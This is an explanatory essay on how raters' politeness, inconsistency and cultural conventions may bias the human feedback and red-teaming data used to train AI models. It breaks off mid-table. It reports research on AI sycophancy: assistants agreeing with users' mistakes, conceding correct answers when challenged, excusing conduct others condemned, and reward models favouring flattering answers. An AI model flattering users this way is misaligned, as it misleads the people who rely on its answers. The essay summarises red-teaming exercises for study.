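One result from this study does look like raters saving their own face. Participants in North America, Oceania and Western Europe answered "I do not understand this message" for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. The comments were in English, so one would expect native speakers to have the least trouble. Some raters in the other regions may have behaved like Dana, who gave a safe score to an explanation she only half followed. They had a particular reason to,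 because the study accepted only people who had said their English was very good. Native speakers may also be quicker to recognise that a comment makes no sense.

Before comparing the ratings, Davani and colleagues removed the answers in which raters admitted they did not understand. If some raters guessed instead of admitting this, their guesses stayed in the dataset.

### Whether higher scores mean greater harm

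Average scores can't show whether a rater distinguishes mild harm from severe harm. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, call this ability "responsiveness to severity" and define it by two requirements:

- **Ordering:** the higher the score a rater gives, the more likely the item should be to be unsafe.
- **Discrimination:** unsafe items should be more likely than safe ones to get high scores.

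They applied this mainly to a dataset of AI-generated images. Ordinary raters scored each image from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), and trained experts following written guidelines labelled it safe or unsafe.

To measure ordering, let *p*<sub>s</sub> be the share of images with score *s* that the experts called unsafe. The metric, which they call monotonic precision area, adds up how far this share rises above its highest level among the lower scores:

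$$\text{ordering} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{s=1}^{4}\sum_{i=0}^{s-1}\left(p_s - \max_{j \le i}\, p_j\right)$$

Dividing by 6 makes the highest possible value 1 on this five-point scale. The metric for discrimination, weighted recall area, is equal to the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe image has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as failures:

$$\text{discrimination} = \sum_{s=1}^{4} P(\text{score} = s \mid \text{unsafe}) \times P(\text{score} < s \mid \text{safe})$$

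Suppose Hannah and Ivan each rate 1,000 images, half of them unsafe.

| Score | Hannah's images | Share unsafe | Ivan's images | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 10% | 260 | 10% |
| 1 | 200 | 30% | 160 | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 50% | 160 | 50% |
| 3 | 200 | 70% | 160 | 50% |
| 4 | 200 | 90% | 260 | 90% |
| **Discrimination** | 0.75 | | 0.75 | |
| **Ordering** | 0.67 | | 0.53 | |

They separate safe from unsafe images equally well. But an image Ivan scores 3 is no more likely to be unsafe than one he scores 1, so a reward model could learn nothing about severity from his middle scores.

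Mishra and colleagues grouped raters by ethnicity, age and gender and compared their ratings with expert labels. The East-Asian and Latinx groups distinguished safe from unsafe images about as well as the other groups, but they had the lowest ordering scores. For East-Asian raters as a whole, the share of images that experts labelled unsafe did not rise consistently as ratings went from 1 to 3.

Ordinary softening has the opposite effect on the metrics from the pattern in the East-Asian and Latinx groups, which weakens the interpretation that these raters avoid condemning an image by picking a vague middle score. When Mishra and colleagues simulated raters who lowered some of their scores, discrimination fell and ordering barely changed. Similarly, if Hannah in the example softened half of her 4s to 2s, her discrimination would fall from 0.75 to 0.70, but her ordering would stay at 0.67.

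A different simulation came closer to the real pattern. The simulated raters gave most images a 0 and gave severe ones a higher score picked at random, which left discrimination nearly intact but sharply reduced ordering. Real raters could produce something similar if they recognised harm but had no clear idea what separates a 2 from a 3, or if they had clear ideas about severity that differed from the experts'.

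The results for specific kinds of harm make a general habit of softening even less likely, at least for Latinx raters. Each cell gives ordering first, then discrimination.

| Group | Sexual content | Violence | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 / 0.64 | 0.31 / 0.54 | 0.21 / 0.51 |
| Black | 0.44 / 0.65 | 0.26 / 0.51 | 0.21 / 0.48 |
| South-Asian | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.25 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.52 |
| East-Asian | 0.41 / 0.66 | 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.19 / 0.51 |
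| Latinx | 0.34 / 0.62 | 0.29 / 0.55 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

Latinx raters had the lowest ordering score for sexual content but one of the highest for bias. A habit of softening criticism would presumably affect both. East-Asian raters scored near the bottom in all three categories, which such a habit could more easily explain, but the gaps are small, and South-Asian raters scored no higher on violence or bias.

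The ranking of groups also depended on who set the standard. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the experts' labels with the judgments of all the other raters, the Black groups had the lowest scores on both metrics, although their own ratings had not changed. The paper's explanation is that the crowd may not see severity as historically marginalised groups do, while the experts' guidelines may have taken those groups' experience into account. A group with a low score therefore disagrees with the chosen reference but may still be right.

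Low ordering is not limited to particular ethnic groups either. In a separate dataset of 107,620 online comments, people who considered religion important had lower ordering scores than those who did not. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), an earlier paper on the image ratings, found that the youngest raters agreed least with the experts about violence.

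East-Asian raters did not share the distinctive way of rating that a common norm might produce. They agreed with one another about as much as they agreed with people from other groups, and the same was true of people in the Sinosphere in *D3CODE*. For one image, which came from the request "stubbed toe nothing gory", the most common score was 4 (the harshest possible) among East-Asian women and 2 among East-Asian men. One image proves very little, but it shows how an average for "East-Asian raters" can hide a large difference between women and men.

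Mishra and colleagues do not state where the raters lived, so the results describe ethnic groups, not countries. An East-Asian rater who grew up in California may have quite different habits from one who grew up in Seoul. Mishra and colleagues warn that metrics like theirs cannot explain why groups differ, and they recommend qualitative follow-up research.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Some apparent leniency may come from raters who have no settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much of the data behind RLHF does not record genuine preferences. They looked for raters who scored nearly identical items differently in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM, introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), contains chatbot conversations with scores from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests,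 from 0 to 100.

The two scores in a similar pair differed by at least 15 points in 20% of such pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a 0 to a reworded version.

Inconsistent raters were also more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted PluriHarms raters by how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or child harm, relative to random selections of that rater's scores. The more consistent half rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. Removing inconsistent raters therefore makes the data stricter, and the paper reports that it changes the majority label for 18.6% of requests.

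The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the paper's summary describes them as the effect of filtering. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. In the appendix's simulation of five-rater panels, the majority label changed for 17 requests when only consistent raters voted, and for 11 when only inconsistent raters did. The 18.6% may combine these counts, in which case filtering out inconsistent raters changes fewer labels than that figure suggests.

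The filter removes the raters who see less harm, which fits leniency. But courtesy should make a rater consistently lenient, and these raters were erratic. They also had little reason to be courteous, because they were rating how dangerous a request was, not the quality of anyone's answer. Ghafouri and colleagues instead suggest that many raters had no real opinion, or formed one on the spot from whichever words caught their attention.

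A simpler statistical explanation may also account for some of the link between inconsistency and leniency. Suppose a theme contains five requests of increasing severity. A strict rater might score them 90, 92, 95, 97 and 100, while a permissive one gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Both rank the requests in the same order, but the permissive rater's scores vary far more within the theme, so the measure could count her as inconsistent. If so, a developer that filtered raters by this measure would remove some people simply for thinking that most requests are fairly harmless.

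There is no sign that raters' inconsistency is cultural. Age, education, politics, religion and several psychological traits explained almost none of it, but the analysis did not include raters' countries, so it can't rule out a national difference.

### Countries where raters almost always agree

Very high agreement raises the opposite problem. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models give safe and culturally appropriate answers to questions about pictures in six Asian countries and territories. For instance, a user might send a photo of a clock and ask, "Should I gift this?" The gift is harmless, but it is taboo in Chinese culture because the phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for attending a funeral. Three local raters judged each answer.

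The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement that occurred, *D*<sub>o</sub>, with the disagreement expected by chance, *D*<sub>e</sub>:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

| Raters | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh and Singapore | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| South Korea, English prompts | above 0.9 |
| South Korea, Korean prompts | about 0.5 |
| Taiwan, Pakistan and India | 0.35 to 0.65 |

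An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement. In *D3CODE*, a similar measure was between 0.09 and 0.14 within regions, although that study deliberately used comments that people were likely to disagree about.

To get an alpha of 0.95, the raters must have flagged mostly the same answers as unsafe or inappropriate. Leniency alone would not produce an alpha above 0.9. If raters called nearly everything safe and scattered a few "unsafe" labels at random, they would agree most of the time, but only about as often as expected by chance, so alpha would be close to zero.

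High agreement could come from clear rules, since raters consulted written standards in borderline cases and some questions, such as whether e-cigarettes are legal in Singapore, had a factual answer. It could also reflect real consensus, since local experts wrote the prompts around taboos and laws they expected people in the area to recognise. In both cases, high agreement is good news for a developer.

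Deference among raters would make agreement scores misleading. If a junior rater chooses the label she thinks a coordinator or senior colleague would choose, her label adds no information, and three matching labels may represent one person's opinion. This deference is close to what Goffman called "lip service". Agreement would be high even if the senior person were far too lenient. Volunteers recruited by local research teams, as in Bangladesh, might feel this pressure more than strangers working for a contractor.

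However, deference does not explain the pattern across the six places very well. Teams in Taiwan and Pakistan also used volunteers, who agreed much less. The Korean prompts are an even better comparison. They were judged by nine of the project's own research partners, eight of them graduate students, while a contractor's raters judged the English prompts. If junior people in a hierarchical setting tend to copy one another, the research partners should have agreed more than the contractor's raters, but they agreed far less. This isn't a clean test because the prompts were in different languages, but it does show that a single country can have both very high and middling agreement.

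Agreement on severity is harder to interpret because when a rater marked an answer safe and left the severity blank, a program filled in the severity as safe. Raters who agreed that an answer was safe could therefore count as agreeing on a severity score that none of them had entered.

A developer could learn more about why raters agree by adding cases that the written standards do not cover. Raters should agree less on these cases if their agreement came from the rules, but not if it came from shared opinion. To check for deference, the developer could have some raters work without contact with the coordinator or one another.

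### The missing comparison of scores by country

PRISM comes closest to a dataset that could show whether people in some countries score chatbots more generously. Its participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They scored answers during their own conversations with the models, much as Nass's students rated the computer that had just taught them. But no published breakdown of the scores by country is known.

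A breakdown by country might not be very informative, because about a quarter of participants lived in the United States, leaving few in most other countries. The problem is worse in *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with 530 of the original participants. Nearly half of them lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, and none of the 14 largest national groups came from East, South or Southeast Asia, the regions that most research on face-saving describes.

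Small groups make modest differences hard to detect. The follow-up included 44 people living in South Africa and 33 in Chile. If people's average scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between these two countries would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so the follow-up could easily miss a real courtesy effect of 5 points.

Participants in PRISM also wrote their own prompts. If people in one country mostly asked for recipes and people in another mostly asked about politics, their scores would differ even if everyone rated candidly. A fair comparison needs people in several countries to score the same answers. Community Alignment, a newer multilingual preference dataset, does not allow this comparison because it records choices between answers rather than scores.

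## Written criticism and red-teaming

Besides scores and labels, developers collect written comments on what is wrong with an answer. They also ask people to find a model's faults by deliberately provoking bad behavior, which is called red-teaming. A comment can be gentler than a low score and still contain the correction, but the correction may be lost when a program turns the comment into training data. In red-teaming, a wish to save face could lead a group to find or report fewer faults. The main multilingual projects do not isolate this effect, and some of their results point to other causes.

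### More ways to soften

A comment gives a rater more ways to be gentle than a score does, because she can hedge, put praise before the criticism, or leave the fault out.

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the right dose of a medicine. The table shows four comments a rater might write about that answer. One developer uses such comments to train a model to revise its answers. Another reduces each comment to a label for whether the answer contains an error.

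| Comment | What the critique offers | Error label |
|---|---|---|
| "The dose is ten times too high." | What to fix and how far off it is | Yes |
| "Maybe double-check the dose?" | Where to look | Unclear |
| "Clear and friendly, though the dose may need a second look." | Where to look and what to keep | Unclear, or "no" if the program goes by tone |
| "Clear and friendly." | Nothing about the dose | No |

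A polite comment can be more useful than a polite score because it can still reveal a fault, even when the rater hedges or opens with praise. A person who reads "maybe double-check the dose" will probably check it, whereas a generous 5 out of 7 gives no hint of a problem. Leaving the fault out does the most damage, because the comment then looks exactly like one from a rater who never noticed the error.

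### Honesty, kindness and appearances

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, built a mathematical model of how people choose such comments. The speaker has three goals: to tell the listener how good the work is, to make the listener feel good, and to appear to care about honesty and kindness in some proportion. The value of a comment *w* about work of true quality *s* is

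$$U(w) = \omega_{\text{inf}} \ln P(s \mid w) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, E[s \mid w] + \omega_{\text{pres}} \ln P(\phi \mid w) - C(w)$$

*P*(*s* | *w*) is the probability the listener assigns to the true quality after hearing the comment, and *E*[*s* | *w*] is the quality the listener expects. *P*(*φ* | *w*) is the probability that the listener credits the speaker with the mix of honesty and kindness she wants to project. The three *ω* terms are the weights of the goals, and *C* is a penalty for longer comments. The speaker tends to pick the comment with the highest value.

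Suppose a poem deserves zero hearts out of three, and the poet asks what a friend thought of it. The table uses the weights that Yoon and colleagues estimated for people who want to be both informative and kind (0.36, 0.11 and 0.54). The listener's beliefs are invented, and the calculation leaves out the penalty for longer comments.

| Comment | Chance the poet concludes "zero hearts" | Hearts the poet expects | Chance of seeming both honest and kind | Value |
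|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −1.64 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 0.20 | 1.35 | 0.50 | −0.81 |
| "It was amazing" | 0.02 | 2.73 | 0.10 | −2.35 |

"It wasn't terrible" scores highest, although it is neither the most honest comment nor the kindest. If the friend did not care how she came across, the values would be −0.03, −0.43 and −1.11, and she would say the poem was terrible.

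To test the model, Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people in the United States what a character would say in scenarios like this one. Participants combined "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the work was bad and the character wanted to be both informative and kind, they chose more negated phrases than when the character had only one of those goals.

The full model explained 97% of the variation in their choices. Removing the direct wish to be kind made the data at least 50,000 times less likely under the model, while removing the wish to make a good impression made them tens of billions of times less likely. Much of the politeness therefore seems to protect the speaker's own face. If that also holds for raters, a rater with no reason to be kind to the model or its makers might still soften a critique because her supervisor will read it.

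The estimated weights also suggest that asking for honesty may make people try to look more honest without making them put more weight on being informative. When the character's goal was to be informative rather than both informative and kind, the weight on information stayed at 0.36, the weight on kindness fell from 0.11 to 0.02, and the character aimed to look more honest. Yoon and colleagues point out that someone who wants to look informative should be more negative than someone who simply is informative, so a whole group could become too critical. A developer that praises raters for tough critiques might therefore get criticisms that the raters don't believe.

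The participants predicted what a character would say to someone's face, choosing from only eight phrases. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the weights may vary between cultures, but they did not test this. A later model, in *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness*, combines strategic choice with what the speaker's community expects, which brings it closer to Ide's view that politeness often follows convention.

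### Comments in people's own words

When people can write freely, they rarely use the phrases in Yoon's experiment. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave the same scenarios to 156 people and three language models from 2024. Of the 1,248 responses, 527 judged the work with a simple adjective, and only 35 of those used a negation. One response called work that deserved zero hearts "interesting". Others hedged ("Maybe you can try something different?") or offered encouragement about next time.

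People hedged less and offered more warmth as the work got better. The language models kept hedging even when the work was good, which makes their hedges less informative. Developers who use models to write critiques may not be able to tell whether "reasonably sound" means that the work is fine or that it has a serious flaw.

Evaluators still preferred the models' comments to the human ones 66% of the time. The highest rate, about 72%, came when the goal was to be informative. Politeness may not have been the reason, because preferred and rejected comments used much the same strategies. Zhao and Hawkins guess that some evaluators ignored the stated goal and picked whichever comment sounded nicer. If so, a developer that selects critiques by popular vote could be selecting for tone.

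The experiment also compared American and British participants. The Americans used a wider range of politeness strategies, especially friendly ones, and the difference was statistically significant. But there were 532 American responses and only 92 British ones, from about 23 people, and smaller samples usually contain less variety. The comparison also measured the variety of strategies, not how plainly people stated faults, so it cannot show whether British or American raters would write blunter critiques, or how either would compare with raters in Japan or China.

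### When a program reads the comment

In Yoon's model, the literal meaning of "not terrible" is about 1.5 hearts out of 3. A program that took the phrase literally would put the worst possible poem in the middle of the scale, or 4 out of 7. A person who knows how people talk about bad poems would probably guess lower.

Conventions that differ between groups make this harder. Suppose half of all answers are bad, and raters in two groups call 30% of good answers "interesting". Raters in the first group also use the word for 30% of bad answers, while raters in the second use it for only 5%. An "interesting" answer is then bad 50% of the time in the first group and 14% of the time in the second. A program that gives the word a single meaning will misjudge at least one group, even if raters within each group understand each other perfectly.

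Preference data can also affect how a model gives feedback. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tracked the weights in Yoon's model while they trained two small language models. They used either a dataset of human choices that emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness, or a synthetic one that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions. Training on the human choices generally led to more weight on kindness and less on information.

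However, the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the choice of dataset, and most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The datasets also differed in too many ways to attribute the result to courteous raters. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer could use Yoon's model to check whether a new batch of preference data makes feedback less frank.

### What a red-teamer has to do

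A red-teamer writes a prompt, decides whether the model's answer is a failure, and may grade how serious the failure is. In some projects, a separate rater does the judging. Concern for face could interfere with each of these steps for a different reason.

Writing an offensive or taboo prompt mainly threatens the tester's own face. A colleague or employer might see sexual or bigoted text with her name on it. If the prompt repeats an insult about her own community, she may also feel she is embarrassing it in front of outsiders.

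Declaring a failure means criticising the people who built the model, so it could prompt the kind of courtesy that Ben shows. But courtesy could also lead a separate rater who checks a tester's report to accept too many failures, because rejecting the report means criticising the tester.

A tester who grades an answer can admit that it was bad but rate it as less serious than she believes it is, as a rater can on any severity scale.

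These effects multiply. If testers write *a* prompts, the model fails on a share *p*, the testers report a share *d* of the failures, and they grade a share *g* of those as serious, the number of serious failures on record is

$$N = a \times p \times d \times g$$

If a team writes 200 prompts, the model fails on 25% of them, and the team reports 90% of the failures and grades 60% of those as serious, the total is 27 serious failures. If concern for face reduces each of these three percentages by a fifth, the total falls to about 14. The original team would have reached the same total with a model that failed on only 13% of prompts, so the developer cannot tell from the total whether the model is safer or the team is being polite.

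The rule for counting failures can matter just as much. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge rate the harmfulness of 1,040 answers from 1 to 5. Counting every score of 3 or more gave a failure rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s, as some researchers do, gave 1.3%. Under the stricter rule, raters who avoid the top score would appear to have found no failures.

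Courtesy may have little effect on how answers are judged in much published red-teaming research, because people often do not do the judging. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 13 used human raters to judge the answers. In the others, face-saving could still affect which prompts people wrote.

### Testers recruited by country, language or identity

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran a red-teaming exercise across Asia and the Pacific in late 2024 and published the results in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts for *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) matched people by race and gender to the group a prompt targeted, but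 worked only in English.

| Project | Testers | Output | What raters or testers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | 54 experts from 9 countries in person, then 308 people from 7 countries online | 2,209 reported failures in person and 3,104 online | Harmful or not harmful |
| Aakanksha and colleagues | Native speakers of 8 languages | 7,419 prompts | Type of harm, and whether it was global or local |
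| Weidinger and colleagues | 225 people of varied race and gender | 8,360 conversations | Four steps from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken" |

None of these is a scale of severity. Even the four steps in *STAR* record how sure a rater was that the model had broken a rule, not how bad the result was. In Singapore, raters struggled to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful" in borderline cases, and some thought a sliding scale would have worked better.

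### The Singapore challenge

Several features of the Singapore exercise should have reduced courtesy toward developers. IMDA hid the models' identities behind codenames, which was especially useful for the Singaporean team, whose partner institute, AI Singapore, had built one of the four models. Testers also earned points for each confirmed failure and bonuses for covering more types of bias. The exercise did less to protect the testers' own face, because many represented well-known institutions. Japan's six participants, for example, came from universities, research institutes and AI organisations, according to the University of Tokyo (2024).

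Face may have mattered most in the choice of topics. In workshops before the challenge, participants discussed nine categories of bias and voted on their countries' main concerns. None of the nine countries put sexual orientation or disability in its top three, and neither became one of the challenge's named categories. Participants may have found other biases more pressing, but they may also have avoided championing a taboo subject in front of colleagues. If nobody tests a category as a result, the model's failures in it go unrecorded.

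Testers reported more failures in regional languages than in English, and raters accepted more of them:

| | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that testers reported | 829 | 1,380 |
| Failures that raters accepted | 408 (49%) | 927 (67%) |

IMDA calls the percentages "success rates", but they leave out every answer that a tester saw and chose not to report. A timid group that reported only the most obvious failures could have a very high success rate.

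The gap between 49% and 67% may come partly from the raters. IMDA's own staff judged the English reports, while each country appointed someone to judge those in its own language. Face-saving may make a rater reluctant to reject a compatriot's report, which would make the models look worse. IMDA reports that acceptance varied a lot between countries and languages, and that testers and raters brought their own ideas of what counts as bias.

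The pattern across languages does not fit a simple account of face either. The models did noticeably worse in every regional language except Mandarin and Hindi than they did in English. Acceptance was relatively high in Korean, Thai and Vietnamese, where one might expect testers to be as restrained as in Mandarin, so the Mandarin result is weak evidence that Chinese testers held back. A more ordinary explanation is that developers have done more safety training in some languages than in others. IMDA urges them to put as much of this work into Asian languages with little training data as into those with more.

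### Whether testers hold back

Red-teamers are allowed to be rude because writing insults can be part of the job. The participants in Singapore readily supplied unflattering stereotypes about people in their own countries, such as that Shanghainese are cunning or that northern Vietnamese are stingy. IMDA also told them to write as ordinary users would, so they could often test for bias without writing anything offensive.

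The prompts that Aakanksha and colleagues collected show no general reluctance either. Each language contributed between 782 and 1,009 prompts, though this is a weak test of willingness because the project aimed for about 900. But the share of prompts about local harms, which often involve insults that only insiders would recognise, was 49% in Filipino, 45% in French, 42% in English and only 19% in Arabic. The Arabic writers may have hesitated to put local insults on paper, or they may have understood "local" more narrowly.

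Aakanksha and colleagues recognised that writers might differ in how harmful they made their prompts, so they also translated the English prompts into the other languages. The translations can be used to check whether some writers held back. If a model failed equally often on the translated prompts in two languages but less often on the prompts originally written in one of them, the writers in that language had probably produced milder prompts.

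*STAR* comes closer to directly testing whether people are reluctant to write insults about their own group. Members of the targeted group wrote half of the attacks on it and outsiders wrote the rest, and their success rates did not differ significantly. Reluctance should have made insiders less successful, but they also know the stereotypes better, so the two effects could have cancelled out.

Insiders judged the conversations more strictly. They decided that the model had broken a rule against hate speech in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Insiders more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often accepted an answer because the model had added a disclaimer or refused part of the request. A team of outsiders could therefore report fewer failures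 because it misses more of them, even if it is no more polite than a team of insiders.

The written explanations in *STAR* also show leniency that has little to do with face. Some raters excused the model because they thought the tester had forced or tricked it into a bad answer. With only the ratings, a reader might have mistaken this for courtesy toward the model.

### Other reasons for a low count

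A group can look reluctant to write attacks when a project has recruited few of its members. Weidinger and colleagues could not find as many Asian men, Hispanic men or non-binary people as they wanted, so they collected fewer attacks on those groups. Any comparison between groups has to account for how many people the project hired from each.

A model's command of a language can raise or lower the number of failures found. Weak safety training in a language makes failures easier to find, but a model that barely understands the language may produce an answer too confused to be harmful. In Singapore, models sometimes replied in the wrong language or mixed several. Raters can also miss a failure when they lack local knowledge. Wan and colleagues note that someone judging a historical claim about an unfamiliar country may accept a fabrication as plausible.

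None of these projects isolates the effect of face-saving. To do that, researchers would have to keep the model, language and task the same and vary only who can see the testers' prompts or whom their reports would embarrass. Until someone does this, a low count from one country is poor evidence that its testers were being polite.

An objective target can at least keep courtesy from affecting the verdict. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a newer edition in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to make applications reveal protected data. A tester succeeded only by obtaining a specific hidden item, so nobody had to decide whether an answer was offensive. This method works for leaked data, but there is no comparable test for whether an answer is insulting.

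## Whether polite raters produce flattering models

Human ratings probably make models slightly more agreeable, but there is little evidence that raters' politeness is the reason. In the preference data researchers have examined, raters slightly favor answers that agree with the user. This preference is weakest in a dataset whose raters were recruited in five countries, and the only known experiment that trained models on ratings from different countries found almost no difference between the models.

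### Sparing the model and sparing the user

A rater who is polite to a model does not necessarily teach it to be polite. Suppose a user describes a weak business plan, and one answer names the main flaw while another praises the plan. If a rater prefers the frank answer but politely inflates both scores by the same amount, the frank answer still wins. A rater who sincerely prefers answers that spare the user's feelings will score the praise higher, and the reward model will learn to favour praise. Politeness toward the model would have the same effect only if it raised scores more for warm answers than for blunt ones, as it might with a rater who softens her scores because the chatbot has been courteous.

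In many datasets the rater is also the user. Someone who asks about her own plan may vote against the frank answer because it stung. In that case she is protecting her own face, not being polite to the model or its makers, but her recorded vote looks the same as Carla's.

### Early evidence that raters reward agreement

In AI research, sycophancy means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with their mistakes. Others had suspected that human feedback encourages it, but Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first showed that five AI assistants of the time were sycophantic. For instance, the assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers.

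To find out whether raters had rewarded this, they used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowd workers chose between pairs of answers. GPT-4 compared 15,000 of the pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the choice:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

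Here *φ*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight of that feature is *α*<sub>i</sub>. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But no single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about 6%, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

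In another test, crowd workers compared two answers to each of 266 misconceptions, one correcting it and one endorsing it. They usually preferred the correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the corrections could not embarrass them, and they could not look anything up. Their errors therefore more likely came from being persuaded than from kindness, especially since the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

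The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that also explained the error above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The model's apparent preference for flattery may therefore be partly a tendency to score curt answers low.

The effect on trained models was mixed. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 against this reward model, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated more of the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be the only cause.

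### Flattery as too much face-saving

Sharma's tests mostly require a fact to check the answer against, which requests for personal advice rarely provide. Cheng and colleagues used the theory of face to define sycophancy in a way that also covers advice. They call a model socially sycophantic when it excessively protects the user's face, either by affirming the user's self-image (positive face) or by avoiding correction and firm guidance (negative face).

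The ELEPHANT test measures five behaviours. For four of them, GPT-4o labelled answers that people and eight language models had written to 3,027 advice questions. For the fifth, the researchers took posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and counted how often a model excused someone the forum had condemned.

| Behaviour | Kind of face | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
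| Comforting the user without criticism | Positive | 76% | 22% |
| Excusing conduct the forum condemned | Positive | 42% | Not applicable |
| Hedged or indirect language | Negative | 87% | 20% |
| Suggesting only coping or reflection | Negative | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the user's framing | Negative | 90% | 60% |

These rates depend on what counts as excessive. The human answers came largely from strangers giving advice online, who may be blunter than friends. Cheng and colleagues also used only English and acknowledge that critics consider their theory of face Western. A hedge that ELEPHANT counts as sycophantic might be ordinary politeness in Japanese.

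The newer test in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists four behaviours, including "moral sycophancy", which means taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is. This behaviour is harder to attribute to a difference in manners. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models the same quarrel as told by each party. Before any correction, the models cleared both narrators in 62.9% of cases, which no consistent moral view could justify.

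To see whether raters reward such answers, Cheng's group applied the first version of ELEPHANT to 1,404 advice questions from three preference datasets. The preferred answers were more comforting and more hedged than the rejected ones. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing or to suggest only coping, so raters seem to have rewarded a gentle tone more than gentle content. (One of the three datasets, which supplied 99 of the questions, contains AI judgments, so that part says nothing about human raters.)

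Politeness alone does not seem to make raters much more likely to choose an answer. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, counted politeness markers in HH-RLHF and found them about equally common in chosen and rejected answers, with a correlation of −0.007 between politeness and being chosen. This result covers all topics, so raters could still prefer gentle wording in personal advice. The count may also have missed a real difference. The "responses" in their length analysis averaged about 950 characters, and their sample data include the whole conversation before each answer. If they counted markers in the same text, most of it would be identical in the chosen and rejected versions.

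### Whether the user deserved agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, is the largest to take into account that agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. It reports that Cheng's group later extended its analysis to four preference datasets and found slightly higher rates of social sycophancy in the preferred answers.

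Bhattacharjee and colleagues used three datasets. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask their own questions and vote between two answers. In HH-RLHF, crowd workers choose as if they had written the request. In Community Alignment, raters in five countries choose among four answers. Its creators designed it to study differences in values.

The analysis had three steps:

1. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 41,783 examples.
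2. An AI grader judged whether each claim was valid, invalid, contested or something else. It also placed each answer on a scale of agreeableness from 0 (strongly challenges the claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it).
3. They computed an agreeability gap, which is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
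|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Gap** | **+10.6%** | **+8.6%** | **+1.5%** |

Many pairs were tied, especially in Community Alignment, and ties pull the gap toward zero. With ties excluded, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment, so ties explain only part of the difference between the datasets. A 59% win rate matters because training can turn a slight preference in the data into a strong tendency in the model, as in the earlier example of the blunt correction.

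The gap also depended on the kind of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
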